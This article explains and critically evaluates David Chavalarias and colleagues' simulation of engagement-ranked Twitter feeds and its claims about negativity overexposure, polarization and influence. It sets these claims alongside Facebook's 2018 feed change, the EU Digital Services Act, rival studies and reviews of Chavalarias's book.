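# David Chavalarias's model of engagement-ranked social media feeds as a systemic risk

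## Engagement ranking and the question Chavalarias set out to test

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts a user sees on a social media platform. Most large platforms build theirs to increase engagement, the measurable reactions to a post, such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. David Chavalarias, a mathematician at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, holds that ranking posts this way damages public debate, whether or not anyone at the platforms intends it. To test the idea, Chavalarias, Paul Bouchaud and Maziyar Panahi wrote a simulation of Twitter (now X) in which artificial users read posts, share some of them and shift their opinions. They ran similar populations under different rankings and compared the results. They posted a preprint, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, in March 2023 and published the final version, *Can a Single Line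 of Code Change Society?*, in a simulation journal in January 2024.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

In the simplest case, a feed draws on recent posts from the accounts a user follows, usually far more than anyone will read. Chavalarias and colleagues put the average number of subscriptions above 300 on Facebook and above 700 on Twitter. For each post, the recommender system estimates the probability that the user will react to it. The estimate may use features of the post (its sentiment, how many people have shared it), the author (their popularity) or the user's history (how often they have shared that author before). The system then sorts the posts from highest to lowest probability.

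Where a platform counts several kinds of reaction, it can give each a weight. The score of a post *m* for a user *i* is then

score(*i*, *m*) = *w*₁·P(like) + *w*₂·P(comment) + *w*₃·P(share) + …

where each P is the predicted probability of that reaction. The weights express the objective, the quantity the system exists to maximize. The rest of the machinery, which may be very large, only serves to estimate the probabilities.

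The user's response to each post becomes training data. If the user shares a post, the prediction counts as a success, and if the user scrolls past, it counts as a failure. Retraining adjusts the estimates accordingly. Next week's feed therefore depends on reactions to this week's feed, and users can only react to posts the ranking has shown them.

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no prediction or retraining. Chavalarias and colleagues use it as their neutral comparison. It is neutral in a limited sense, because an account that posts forty times a day still takes up more room than one that posts twice. But a post's tone doesn't affect its position, so the feed has, on average, the same mix of negative and other posts that the followed accounts produce.

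### Facebook's change of January 2018

The paper opens with a change to News Feed that Facebook announced on 11 January 2018. The feed would highlight the posts people were most likely to engage with, according to *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing* (Ortutay, 2018). *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*, published by the Lincoln Daily News at the time, noted that the company's software had already for years favoured material it predicted people would like or comment on. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, described the purpose similarly in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018), as connecting with people more and "consuming media in isolation"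 less.

The details came out in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal obtained a large set of internal Facebook documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company measured meaningful interaction with a point system. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned thirty, with further multipliers for the relationship between the people involved. Without the multipliers, a post with a hundred likes and no comments scores 100, while a post with ten likes and five significant comments scores 160, whether the comments come from friends offering congratulations or strangers arguing.

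Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in autumn 2018 that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was going viral while its other work struggled. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder, and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties reported that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

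One component of the system, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. Early tests indicated that weakening this component for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. When the team responsible proposed a wider rollout, Zuckerberg would not pursue it if it reduced engagement. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

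The tests on downstream MSI are the nearest thing to an experiment in the Journal's account, and they concern false content, not anger or polarization. The other evidence is mostly testimony. Peretti had lost traffic to the change, and political parties that campaign negatively have a motive to blame the software. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed. Still, the complaints carry more weight because Facebook's own analysts, who had better data than anyone outside, took them seriously enough to propose fixes.

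Chavalarias and colleagues simplify the story when they say that Facebook set out to favour whatever generates the most engagement. The company had told investors and users to expect less time on the site, and time spent did fall. Internal memos do support the commercial part of their account, since they show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that the change was partly an attempt to reverse this. The episode also explains the paper's title, which refers to a few lines of code in the preprint and a single line in the journal version, because new weights take up very little space in a program. The paper asks whether such a small edit can alter human relationships and society as a whole. Facebook's history cannot answer this, because nobody could observe the Facebook of 2018 with the old weights still in place, but a simulation makes that comparison easy.

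### From the Politoscope to the simulation

A simulation of this kind depends on how realistic its artificial users are, and the group had an unusual source of data for modelling them. Chavalarias directs the Complex Systems Institute of Paris Île-de-France, a CNRS research centre whose Politoscope project has collected tweets about French politics continuously since 2016. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* (Gaumont, Panahi and Chavalarias, 2018) describes the method. The researchers tracked more than three thousand political figures and a few dozen keywords over the eleven months before the 2017 presidential election, and collected nearly 60 million tweets from 2.4 million accounts.

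Gaumont and colleagues then grouped the accounts by their retweets (posts republished unchanged), ignoring what the tweets said. They linked two accounts if one had retweeted the other, and the more often this happened, the stronger the link. An algorithm searched the network for groups whose members retweeted each other much more than they retweeted outsiders. In French politics, these groups correspond to recognisable parties and factions. The researchers checked the result against human readings of 5,000 account profiles and against events in the campaign. For instance, they could follow supporters of Alain Juppé, a moderate on the right, as they drifted towards Emmanuel Macron after the right's primary.

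According to the CNRS (2018), the team found barely 5,000 tweets, out of nearly 60 million, with links that the newspaper Le Monde had flagged as false, though the researchers thought this was an underestimate. Two political communities had circulated nearly three quarters of these tweets. If falsehoods make up so little of political traffic, fact-checking doesn't address most of what people read, and the abstract of the 2024 paper calls for researchers to look beyond fact-checking and moderation to recommender systems.

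By the time of the simulation, the database had grown to some 500 million political tweets. It covers people who argue about politics on Twitter, who differ considerably from the French electorate. The CNRS (2022) reported that in the map for autumn 2021, the period the model draws on, the two largest communities had formed around the far-right figures Florian Philippot (29%) and Éric Zemmour (20%). Both communities had barely existed before the pandemic.

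Chavalarias named the effect at the centre of the work "algorithmic negativity bias" in the book *Toxic Data* (2022, new edition 2025). The book makes the broader argument that the large technology companies' business model, selling social influence, is incompatible with the survival of democracies (quoted in Schuh, *Les réseaux sociaux, incompatibles avec la démocratie ?*). The model grew out of Bouchaud's master's thesis in physics at the Politecnico di Torino, *Faithful playground for online social dynamics studies* (2022), which Chavalarias co-supervised. Bouchaud calibrated artificial Twitter users on Politoscope data and reported that plausible recommender systems overexposed them to negative content. Bouchaud also found strong fragmentation of opinion, especially where the ranking relied on users' past interactions with each other.

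### Two biases, and two meanings of polarization

The argument relies on only two biases, both familiar to psychologists. Negativity bias is the tendency to give more attention to negative information than to neutral or positive information. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the news choices of roughly 25,000 users of the app SmartNews for six months and found evidence of stable individual differences in this bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. On Twitter, it shows up as a reluctance to retweet people whose politics are far from one's own.

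Ranking can magnify a small bias in a user's behaviour. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 100 posts in a day, 30 of them negative, and the user has time to read 20. The user shares 3% of the negative posts they see and 2% of the others. A chronological feed would show them about six negative posts. A recommender system that ranked posts by how likely the user was to share them, using only their sentiment, would put all 30 negative posts first, so the user would see only negative posts. A difference of one percentage point in sharing rates would therefore raise the proportion of negative posts the user sees from about 30% to 100%.

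Chavalarias and colleagues measure this effect with Γ (gamma), the share of negative posts in a user's feed divided by their share among all posts from the accounts the user follows. Here the chronological feed gives 30% over 30%, or 1, and the ranked feed gives 100% over 30%, about 3.3. Any value above 1 means the user is overexposed to negative posts. Real systems also use many other features, which weaken the effect. For example, a post from an author the user retweets every day may outrank a stranger's angry post, in which case confirmation bias also affects the feed.

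Polarization can mean at least two things, which the literature on social media often conflates. Ideological fragmentation occurs when opinions become more alike within groups and further apart between them. Affective polarization is the dislike that people on one political side have for those on the other. It can occur without much fragmentation, since people may hate each other over modest differences of policy. The simulated users have opinions but no feelings about other groups, so the model can represent only fragmentation. Chavalarias and colleagues nonetheless frame their paper with the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and a survey in which 52% of Trump voters and 41% of Biden voters agreed to some degree that it was time to split the country. This is evidence of hostility at least as much as of distance in opinion, so a model of opinions does not explain it by itself.

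### Systemic risk and the Digital Services Act

In *Réseaux sociaux*, a 2026 interview in the journal *Droits & Libertés*, Chavalarias defined "systemic" by scale. The platforms reach billions of people, so any malfunction that can harm public debate, deliberate or not, affects a significant part of humanity.

European law uses "systemic risk" more narrowly. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) obliges very large platforms to assess systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service", including its algorithms, or from how people use it. These risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, public health, civic discourse and elections. Platforms must assess them at least once a year, and also before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The duty applies to services with at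 least 45 million monthly users in the Union, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which may include changing their recommender systems.

The text that the Council of the European Union adopted requires platforms to publish their risk assessments, though they may remove confidential information, and to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data to study systemic risks. Article 38 entitles users to a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling them, which in practice is often a chronological feed. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz, of the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, observes that platforms do not make this option the default and that few people choose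 it. Szymielewicz also reports that the first round of risk assessments focused on content moderation and neglected risks from design.

None of these articles forbids engagement ranking, but they give legal weight to harm that can come from the order of posts even when every post is lawful. Content moderation cannot address this kind of harm. Researchers at the Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, argue that ranking for engagement gives negative and conflict-driven political messages a structural advantage, and that this is a systemic risk to civic discourse as the Act defines it. A regulator who wanted to act on that view would need evidence that optimizing for engagement itself causes the harm.

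### What the paper claims

Chavalarias and colleagues make three claims about recommender systems that solely maximize engagement: these systems overexpose users to negative content, polarize opinion in the sense of ideological fragmentation, and concentrate influence (measured by retweets) among the users who post the most negative content. In the abstract, they call these users "toxic", but the model classifies posts only as negative or not negative, and a negative post, such as a gloomy remark about inflation, need not contain an insult or threat.

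Chavalarias and his coauthors say that these results follow "necessarily", and their preprint concludes that the platforms have "not a user behavior problem but a technology problem" unless the companies prove otherwise. The results are necessary only if the recommender systems "solely" optimize engagement. Commercial recommender systems are trade secrets, so the authors infer their objective from leaks and official announcements. The best documented leak describes Facebook's point system, which did reward engagement but weighted some reactions thirty times as heavily as others and adjusted for who was interacting with whom.

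## How the simulated Twitter works and what it found

Twitter's ranking code was still secret when Chavalarias and colleagues wrote their preprint, so they trained their own recommender system and had it rank posts for a population of artificial users. This is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple individuals follow rules and researchers observe how the whole population behaves. The preprint gives the rules and results in detail, and the abstract of the journal version repeats its two headline figures. Some users were overexposed to negative content by "up to 300%", and "toxic" users were more than twice as common in the most influential 1% as in the population. The journal abstract lists polarization first among the findings, while the preprint began with overexposure.

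### One simulated day

Each step of the simulation represents a day. Every agent *i* has an opinion *o*ᵢ, a number between −1 and 1 that marks its position on a map of French politics. The map is a circle where −1 and 1 meet, so agents at 0.9 and −0.9 are only 0.2 apart. During the day, each agent publishes posts that express its opinion exactly. The proportion of negative posts varies from agent to agent.

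The recommender system ranks the previous day's posts from the accounts the agent follows. It predicts which posts the agent will share using XGBoost, a machine-learning program that combines many small decision trees.

The agent scrolls through the feed and stops at random to read. It is *Bn*ᵢ times as likely to stop at a negative post as at any other, and negativity bias enters the rules only at this step. Whether the agent shares a post it has read depends on how far the author's opinion is from its own, regardless of the post's tone. Negative posts still collect more shares, because agents can only share what they have read. For example, an agent that stops at 20% of neutral posts and 30% of negative ones (a *Bn* of 1.5), and shares half of what it reads, will share 10% of the neutral posts in its feed and 15% of the negative ones. The recommender can learn this difference.

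The probability that an agent shares a post falls roughly exponentially with the distance between its opinion and the author's. In one of the two experiments, the curve had a mean of 0.2. If an agent always shares a post that matches its own opinion exactly, this curve gives a 37% chance of sharing one from an author 0.2 away, 8% at a distance of 0.5, and under 1% from the opposite side of the circle. Many earlier models instead used a fixed threshold, beyond which agents ignored each other.

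After sharing a post by agent *j*, agent *i* changes its opinion:

new *o*ᵢ = *o*ᵢ + λᵢ(*o*ⱼ − *o*ᵢ)

The preprint gives the bracket as *o*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ, which must be a misprint because it would always be zero. λᵢ measures how easily others influence the agent. If λᵢ is 0.1, an agent with an opinion of 0.1 moves to 0.12 after sharing a post from an author with an opinion of 0.3.

Agents also keep a running score of their disagreement with each account they follow:

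new δᵢⱼ = γ(δᵢⱼ + *n*ᵢⱼ·|*o*ᵢ − *o*ⱼ|)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of posts written or passed on by *j* that *i* read that day, and γ, a number below 1, makes old disagreements fade. (This γ is unrelated to Γ, the measure of overexposure.) When the score passes a threshold τ, the agent unfollows the account and follows a random contact of one of its own contacts instead. With γ at 0.9 and τ at 0.5, as in the paper, an agent that reads one post a day from an account 0.1 away will unfollow it after eight days. If the account is only 0.05 away, the score levels off at 0.45 and the agent never unfollows it. Only posts that the agent has read count towards the score, so the ranking also affects which accounts the agent unfollows.

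### What the authors measured and what they assumed

Chavalarias and colleagues set the values in these rules using the Politoscope's tweets about French politics from autumn 2021. They used data from the 110,000 most active users to estimate how often people post and retweet. They placed users on the circular map according to whom those users retweeted, as Gaumont and colleagues had done for the 2017 election.

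To find the rule for changing opinions, the researchers ran a program that searched combinations of arithmetic and trigonometric functions for the one that best matched users' movements across the map. It found the linear rule above, which modellers had used for two decades, mostly without testing it on data. The researchers then fitted a separate λ for each user. After thirty simulated days, more than 75% of the fitted opinions were within 0.05 of the real ones. Users who hardly moved are easy to fit, so the results for larger shifts are more informative. For these shifts, the error was under 25% of the shift in more than 60% of cases. The researchers also forecast opinions for November, after the period they had fitted, and report similar accuracy.

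The sharing curves come from the distances between users and the people they retweeted. Twitter's own algorithm had influenced which tweets users saw, so the researchers corrected the curves using quote tweets (reposts with a comment added), which people often use to answer opponents. The curves differ between political camps. Emmanuel Macron's supporters, for instance, retweeted people further away on their right than on their left, while supporters of the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon did the opposite.

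The data on tone are more limited, covering 190,000 political tweets by 500 users. Chavalarias's team used CamemBERT, a French language model, to classify each tweet as negative or not. They then gave each agent a level of negativity typical of users with similar opinions.

Chavalarias and colleagues say they measured every parameter except γ and τ, which they set by hand, and report that their conclusions held when they tried other values. Some of the model's rules are also assumptions. The researchers had no record of which tweets appeared on anyone's screen, so they assumed that agents read until they have made their usual number of retweets for the day or have run out of posts. As a result, the better the recommender predicts what an agent will share, the sooner the agent stops reading, whereas real platforms rank posts to try to keep people on the site longer.

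### Four feeds and two experiments

Chavalarias and his co-authors compared four feeds. Chrono is chronological. The other three all rank posts by the probability that the agent will share them, but they use different data (input features) to predict it.

Neg uses only sentiment, meaning whether a post is negative and what proportion of the agent's past retweets were negative. Pop uses the number of retweets the post has received, the average number its author receives, and how often the agent has retweeted that author before. PopNeg uses all of these features. How often the agent had retweeted the author was by far the most informative feature for predicting shares. It describes a relationship between two accounts and has little to do with popularity, so the name "Pop" is slightly misleading.

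In the first experiment, the authors simulated one month on the real network of retweets and quotes. They used this network rather than Twitter's list of who follows whom because Twitter's algorithm might never show a user some of the accounts they follow. In the second, they created 25,000 agents with characteristics drawn from the French data and connected them in an artificial network where a few accounts have very many followers and most have few. They simulated two months and repeated the simulation ten times. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2024) posted *Replication Data for* the study on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, the day before the journal version appeared.

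The month on the real network gave the following results.

| Feed | Average Γ | Users with Γ above 3.5 | Fragmentation of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrono | 1 | 3.1% | baseline |
| Neg | 1.26 | 2.6% | same as Chrono |
| Pop | above 1, lower than Neg | 2.6% | higher |
| PopNeg | above 1, lower than Neg | 3.6% | higher |

### Overexposure to negative posts

A Γ of 1.26 means that negative posts make up a 26% larger share of the feed than of the followed accounts' output. If 30% of the posts by followed accounts are negative, then 0.30 × 1.26 = 37.8% of the feed is negative. In a feed of fifty posts, the agent would see about nineteen negative posts instead of fifteen.

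This 26% is the average under Neg, the feed with the highest overexposure. The abstracts of both versions omit it and give only the figure of up to 300% for some users, which could mean a Γ of 3 or of 4. The 300% figure is weak evidence against engagement ranking, because Chrono produced extreme cases too. Under Chrono, 3.1% of users had a Γ above 3.5, more than under Neg or Pop and only slightly fewer than under PopNeg.

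Chance probably explains many of these cases. Even with no ranking, an agent that sees only five posts, from accounts whose posts are 10% negative, has about an 8% chance of seeing two or more negative posts, which would give it a Γ of at least 4. Chavalarias and colleagues note that extreme values also occur among users who follow many accounts, but those users may still see only a few posts.

Γ also has a ceiling, since a feed cannot be more than 100% negative. An agent can reach 3.5 only if less than 29% of the posts by the accounts it follows are negative. The preprint cites an estimate in Le Monde that more than half of French political messages on Twitter were negative by 2022, and for someone whose followed accounts post at that rate, Γ cannot exceed 2. The extreme values must therefore belong to users whose followed accounts post unusually few negative messages. The preprint warns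 that such overexposure can plunge people into toxic environments, but a user whose feed rises from 5% to 20% negative has a Γ of 4 and still sees mostly neutral or positive posts.

The average is better evidence. It is 1 under Chrono and above 1 under all three engagement rankings, including Pop, which has no information about tone. Pop can still favour negative posts because agents read them more readily and so share them more, which raises their retweet counts. In tests on the artificial network that varied the strength of negativity bias, Γ rose above 1 as soon as agents had any bias, and its size hardly depended on how strong the bias was. An error in estimating people's negativity bias would therefore have little effect on the result.

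The authors conclude that engagement ranking will lead "with certainty" to overexposure as long as users favour negative content. A simulation cannot prove this for every possible recommender system, and they tried only one learning method with three sets of features. Still, the word "necessarily" is easier to defend for this claim than for the paper's other two. They also suggest that following more accounts increases overexposure, because the recommender has more negative posts to choose from. The evidence is very slight, a correlation of 0.02 among users who follow fewer than ten accounts, which is statistically significant only because the sample is so large.

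### Fragmentation of opinion

To measure fragmentation, Chavalarias and colleagues looked for groups of agents that often retweeted each other. They calculated the spread of opinions inside the average group and the spread of the groups' average opinions, and divided each by the spread of opinions in the whole population. Opinion is more fragmented when the first ratio falls and the second rises.

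On the real network, Neg scored the same as Chrono on both measures, so it did not fragment opinion any further, even though it maximized predicted sharing and overexposed agents to negative posts more than any other feed. Pop and PopNeg did increase fragmentation, and because they had the same objective as Neg, the difference must come from their input features. The most likely cause is the record of how often an agent has retweeted each author, which brings confirmation bias into the ranking, as in Bouchaud's thesis.

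Chavalarias and his co-authors point out that Twitter's own recommendations had already shaped the real network for years, so a month of simulation might miss much of what a ranking does. For example, the retweet network divided into groups about equally sharply under all four feeds. On the artificial network, which had no political groups at the start, they report that algorithmic ranking increased both this division and the fragmentation of opinion compared with Chrono. These results support their claim better than those from the real network. Still, Pop and PopNeg did affect opinion on the real network within the same month.

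The paper's results therefore do not support "necessarily" for polarization, at least over a month on a network like Twitter's. One could reasonably argue that a company whose only goal is engagement would never leave out the best predictor of sharing, and would end up with something like PopNeg. Some of the data support this. PopNeg reproduced the number of pairs of real users who retweeted each other more than ten times a month, while Chrono gave too few and Pop too many, though none of the four feeds got the weaker ties right. Real opinion groups were also even more uniform than those under Pop and PopNeg. But the argument depends on what companies are likely to build, and does not show that the objective polarizes people by itself. The paper itself recommends that regulators look at the data that recommender systems use.

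The paper's main claim is worded more strongly in some places than in others. On a personal website, Bouchaud lists the paper under a title in which optimizing engagement "Necessarily Entails Systemic Risks". The published title refers only to "The Systemic Risks of Optimizing Engagement". The journal abstract keeps "necessarily" among its findings but ends by attributing the risks to "certain implementations" of recommender systems.

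### Influence of the most negative agents

The third claim is based on the artificial network. After two simulated months, agents who posted only negative content were more than twice as common among the 1% with the most retweets per post (about 250 of the 25,000 agents) as in the whole population. They were most overrepresented under Neg and PopNeg. Agents who were negative half the time were as common in the top 1% as in the population. Under the three engagement rankings, agents who never posted anything negative were absent from the top 1%.

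Chrono also gave negative agents more than their share of influence, to a degree the authors call significant. Even without a ranking, agents stop more readily at negative posts and so share more of them, which makes the agents who wrote them popular. The phrase "more than twice as numerous" compares the top 1% with the population, so it combines the effect of the ranking with that of the agents' own bias. Comparing each feed with Chrono isolates the effect of the ranking, and shows that the engagement rankings increase an advantage negative agents already have.

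### Limits of the model

The model covers only very active users with a political position, in a single country in the months before a presidential election. Someone who uses the platform to follow football may react quite differently to negative posts or to opponents.

A more technical problem is that the model measures a user's opinion from retweets and lets agents change their opinion only by retweeting. A real user who starts to retweet new people will move towards them on the map whether or not they have changed their mind, so the good fit of the opinion rule may partly reflect how the map was drawn. Agents who read without retweeting never change their opinion, so the model leaves out people who are influenced by posts they don't share.

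Some of the omissions may make the model understate the effects of engagement ranking. Each agent keeps roughly the same tone throughout, however many retweets its negative posts attract, whereas the Polish party turned negative after Facebook's 2018 change. If many real users adapt similarly, the supply of negative posts will grow. Γ would not measure this growth because it compares the feed only with what followed accounts already publish.

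## Is the objective to blame? The argument, its rivals and its reception

Chavalarias blames feeds full of negative posts on the software's goal of maximizing engagement, rather than on the people who write the posts or the platform's owner. His main evidence is the simulation, but his argument goes beyond its results, and other researchers explain the same problems differently.

### A harm nobody intended

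The argument starts from a simulation in which a system trained to predict shares learns to favour negative posts because people read them more readily. Chavalarias and colleagues expect this bias to grow as the system keeps learning from users' reactions. They argue that flawed human attention and a business that profits from engagement are enough to produce it, even if nobody at the company intends it.

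The size of the platforms turns this distortion into a problem for society. Chavalarias made this point under oath on 10 March 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026). He said that people spend an average of two hours a day on social networks, which are the main source of news for one French person in five. Users have time to read only about 3% of what the accounts they follow publish, he said, so the software that picks this 3% does the work of an editor, although most users think the platforms deliver whatever their contacts send, as email does.

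If Chavalarias is right, fact-checking and moderation do not address the cause, because a feed of true, lawful and polite posts can still make the world look worse than it is.

The last step of the argument, from a skewed feed to a damaged society, has the least support. The model doesn't include votes or hostility between groups. At the hearing, Chavalarias cited a field experiment on X in which, by his account, the algorithm changed the opinions of 5 to 7% of participants on matters such as Volodymyr Zelensky or the trials of Donald Trump, and those of up to 15% of independents. He said this 15% was roughly the gap between Trump and Kamala Harris in the popular vote. The comparison doesn't show that a feed could swing an election, because someone who changes their mind about Zelensky may still vote the same way, and independents are only part of the electorate.

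### The paper's remedies

Chavalarias and his coauthors make four proposals in the preprint. Regulators should examine the types of data that feed recommender systems and possibly ban some of them. Platforms should dampen negativity bias at the level of the individual user, before it spreads to the whole network. Governments should limit business secrecy where it hinders regulation, and companies should open their data to researchers.

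The simulation only partly supports banning some types of data. The authors say that popularity measures in particular make a platform more toxic. But banning popularity data and users' history with each author would leave something like Neg, which avoided the extra fragmentation on the real network but had the highest overexposure. Banning sentiment data would leave something like Pop, with less overexposure but more fragmentation. None of the combinations they tried brought both down to the level of a chronological feed.

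The authors do not say how a platform would dampen negativity bias. It could lower the score of negative posts according to each user's bias. For the user in the earlier example, who shares 3% of negative posts and 2% of others, dividing the predicted probability for negative posts by 1.5 would bring the feed from entirely negative back to about 30% negative. If the user reads 20 posts a day, their average daily shares would fall from 0.60 to 0.46. The platform would lose almost a quarter of this user's shares, so it might not make the change voluntarily. A weaker correction might achieve little, because overexposure in the simulation hardly depended on how strong the agents' bias was, as long as they had some.

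A platform that made this correction would no longer be maximizing engagement. Oddly, although the paper blames that objective, it doesn't explicitly recommend in any of its four proposals that companies replace it.

The proposals on secrecy and data access would let outsiders check whether anything had changed. X has published its algorithm at various times, but Chavalarias told the inquiry that the code is useless without its parameters. He compared it to a tax law that sets out the income brackets but not the rates, so nobody can tell whether it favours the rich or the poor. Researchers would also need to see which posts go into the system and which come out, to verify that the company uses the code it published. Chavalarias said he had requested such data without success.

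### Could the network do it alone?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, give reasons to think that many of the problems would remain without engagement ranking. They built a small platform with 500 users, all played by a large language model (GPT-4o-mini). Each user had a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each step, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

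After 10,000 steps, the users had sorted themselves into political camps. If the index Larooij and Törnberg report has its usual definition, about 92% of follows were between users on the same political side. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. Stronger partisans tended to have more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

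Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to how reposts build the network. A repost introduces the original poster to new readers, some of whom become followers. People tend to repost what provokes them or suits their side, so accounts that post such material become more visible, and their new followers then see more of it. If this is the main cause, adjusting the ranking will not be enough. Platforms would have to change how reposts spread and how people find accounts to follow.

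However, Larooij and Törnberg overstate their result when they say that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from followed accounts and five from strangers. The platform chose the strangers' posts from those with many reposts, so half of the feed already favoured engagement.

They also tried a version in which the strangers' posts appeared in chronological order, which is a better test. The most followed user then had 56 followers on average, down from 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Much of the concentration of influence therefore came from the ranking, as Chavalarias would expect. But the political camps were as separate as before, and the link between extreme views and influence became stronger.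 The stronger link conflicts with the French simulation, where engagement ranking increased the advantage of negative agents, though strong partisans are not necessarily negative. Larooij and Törnberg did not measure overexposure to negative posts, so their study does not test Chavalarias's best-supported claim.

Another of their tests suggests the objective does matter. They ranked the strangers' posts by signs of empathy and reasoning instead of reposts. Links within the same political side fell from about 92% to 87%, and partisans lost much of their advantage. But attention became slightly more concentrated, because a few high-scoring posts dominated.

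Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated users vary less than real ones and that results can change when researchers repeat a test. Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with two other language models, but a simulation can reproduce familiar patterns and still be wrong about how people would react to a new feed. To address this, the 2026 paper compares the simulated effect of a change with the results of a field experiment on humans. Neither Larooij and Törnberg nor Chavalarias's team made such a comparison, although the agents in Chavalarias's model at least follow rules fitted to real users.

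Ranking also had an effect in Belkin and Madsen's *Recommender systems issue polarization in social networks* (2025). Their agents were rational Bayesians, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but personalized recommendations still polarized them slightly. Giving users a taste for novelty did not significantly reduce the effect. Personalization can therefore divide people even without the biases in Chavalarias's model. This fits the French result that fragmentation depended on the input features, and suggests that a personalized feed with a different objective might polarize people too.

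### Musk and the choices of an owner

A company that has chosen engagement as its objective still has to set the weights, decide which posts to penalize and make any exceptions, and its owner may have political aims as well as commercial ones. On this view, two platforms that both rank by engagement could have very different effects, and the remedy would be to monitor the owner's influence and the detailed rules.

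*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers used the feeds of 806 American Twitter users from February 2023, less than four months after Elon Musk bought the company. Each user's engagement-ranked and chronological feeds came from the same time. Most participants leaned left, so for the main comparisons they matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left.

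Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The Associated Press, the New York Times and Reuters all reached fewer people in the ranked feed. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure overall and left-leaning accounts lost it, even in the feeds of Democrats.

The researchers then compared 2,667 accounts, adjusting for how they posted, whether Twitter had verified them and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them since buying the company. After these adjustments, right-leaning accounts had no advantage. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets (tweets that stir up conflict) gained exposure, and those Musk had interacted with gained the most. He had interacted with 17% of the right-leaning accounts and 4% of the left-leaning ones. Interaction with Musk was associated with reaching about 1.5 more people out of 376, a large effect compared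 with the change in most accounts' exposure. But left-leaning accounts still lost exposure compared with neutral ones, so posting style and Musk's attention do not explain the whole political difference.

The finding on agitating tweets supports Chavalarias, since one would expect a system that maximizes engagement to promote them. Even without a special rule, such a system might also promote the accounts Musk replied to, because his replies bring them a large audience and many reactions. The study cannot distinguish this from deliberate favouritism, or rule out that Musk replied to accounts the ranking had already shown him. The label "agitating" is also rough, because a language model assigned it and one of the researchers checked only 200 tweets, finding moderate agreement.

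Chavalarias himself supplied further evidence that owners matter. He told the inquiry that overexposure to toxic posts on Twitter rose from 32% to 49% after Musk's purchase, and attributed the rise to Musk's changes. Twitter already ranked posts by predicted engagement before the purchase, so engagement ranking alone cannot explain the rise. If Musk's engineers changed the weights given to different reactions, that could count as changing the objective, and the disagreement would then be partly about what "objective" means.

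At the hearing, Chavalarias distinguished the harm done by the platforms' design, which requires no bad intentions, from the political use of platforms by some owners, who now openly treat them as weapons. One of his examples of political use was Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram, who messaged all the app's Spanish users to criticize a law banning minors from social media. Durov did not need a recommender system to do this, so a rule about recommender objectives would not have prevented it.

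### Reviewers and deputies

In a June 2026 review of the book *Toxic Data*, Schuh, a professor of French literature at Paris Nanterre, calls it well documented and well argued, but doubts that Twitter is a reliable guide to public opinion. Many journalists use Twitter but much of the population does not, and the book does not examine how Twitter interacts with other media. Schuh suggests limiting some of the book's hypotheses to Twitter. He also asks whether anyone could repeat the research now that X has closed free access to its data. This problem is worse for new studies than for the 2024 paper, which has published replication files.

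Schuh also complains that the book neglects manipulation by the platforms' owners. He cites Musk's use of Grok, the chatbot built into X, as a way to control what people read about the past and the present. Chavalarias had addressed owners' political use of their platforms at the hearing in March, though in different terms.

According to Schuh, the book argues that platforms actively seek polarization, because divided populations are easier to predict and so more profitable. The paper's argument does not depend on this motive, which makes it easier to defend. The paper's conclusions are also much narrower, and its simulation does not test the book's "conjecture" that, in an economy built on selling social influence, democracies can only be a stage on the way to illiberal or totalitarian government.

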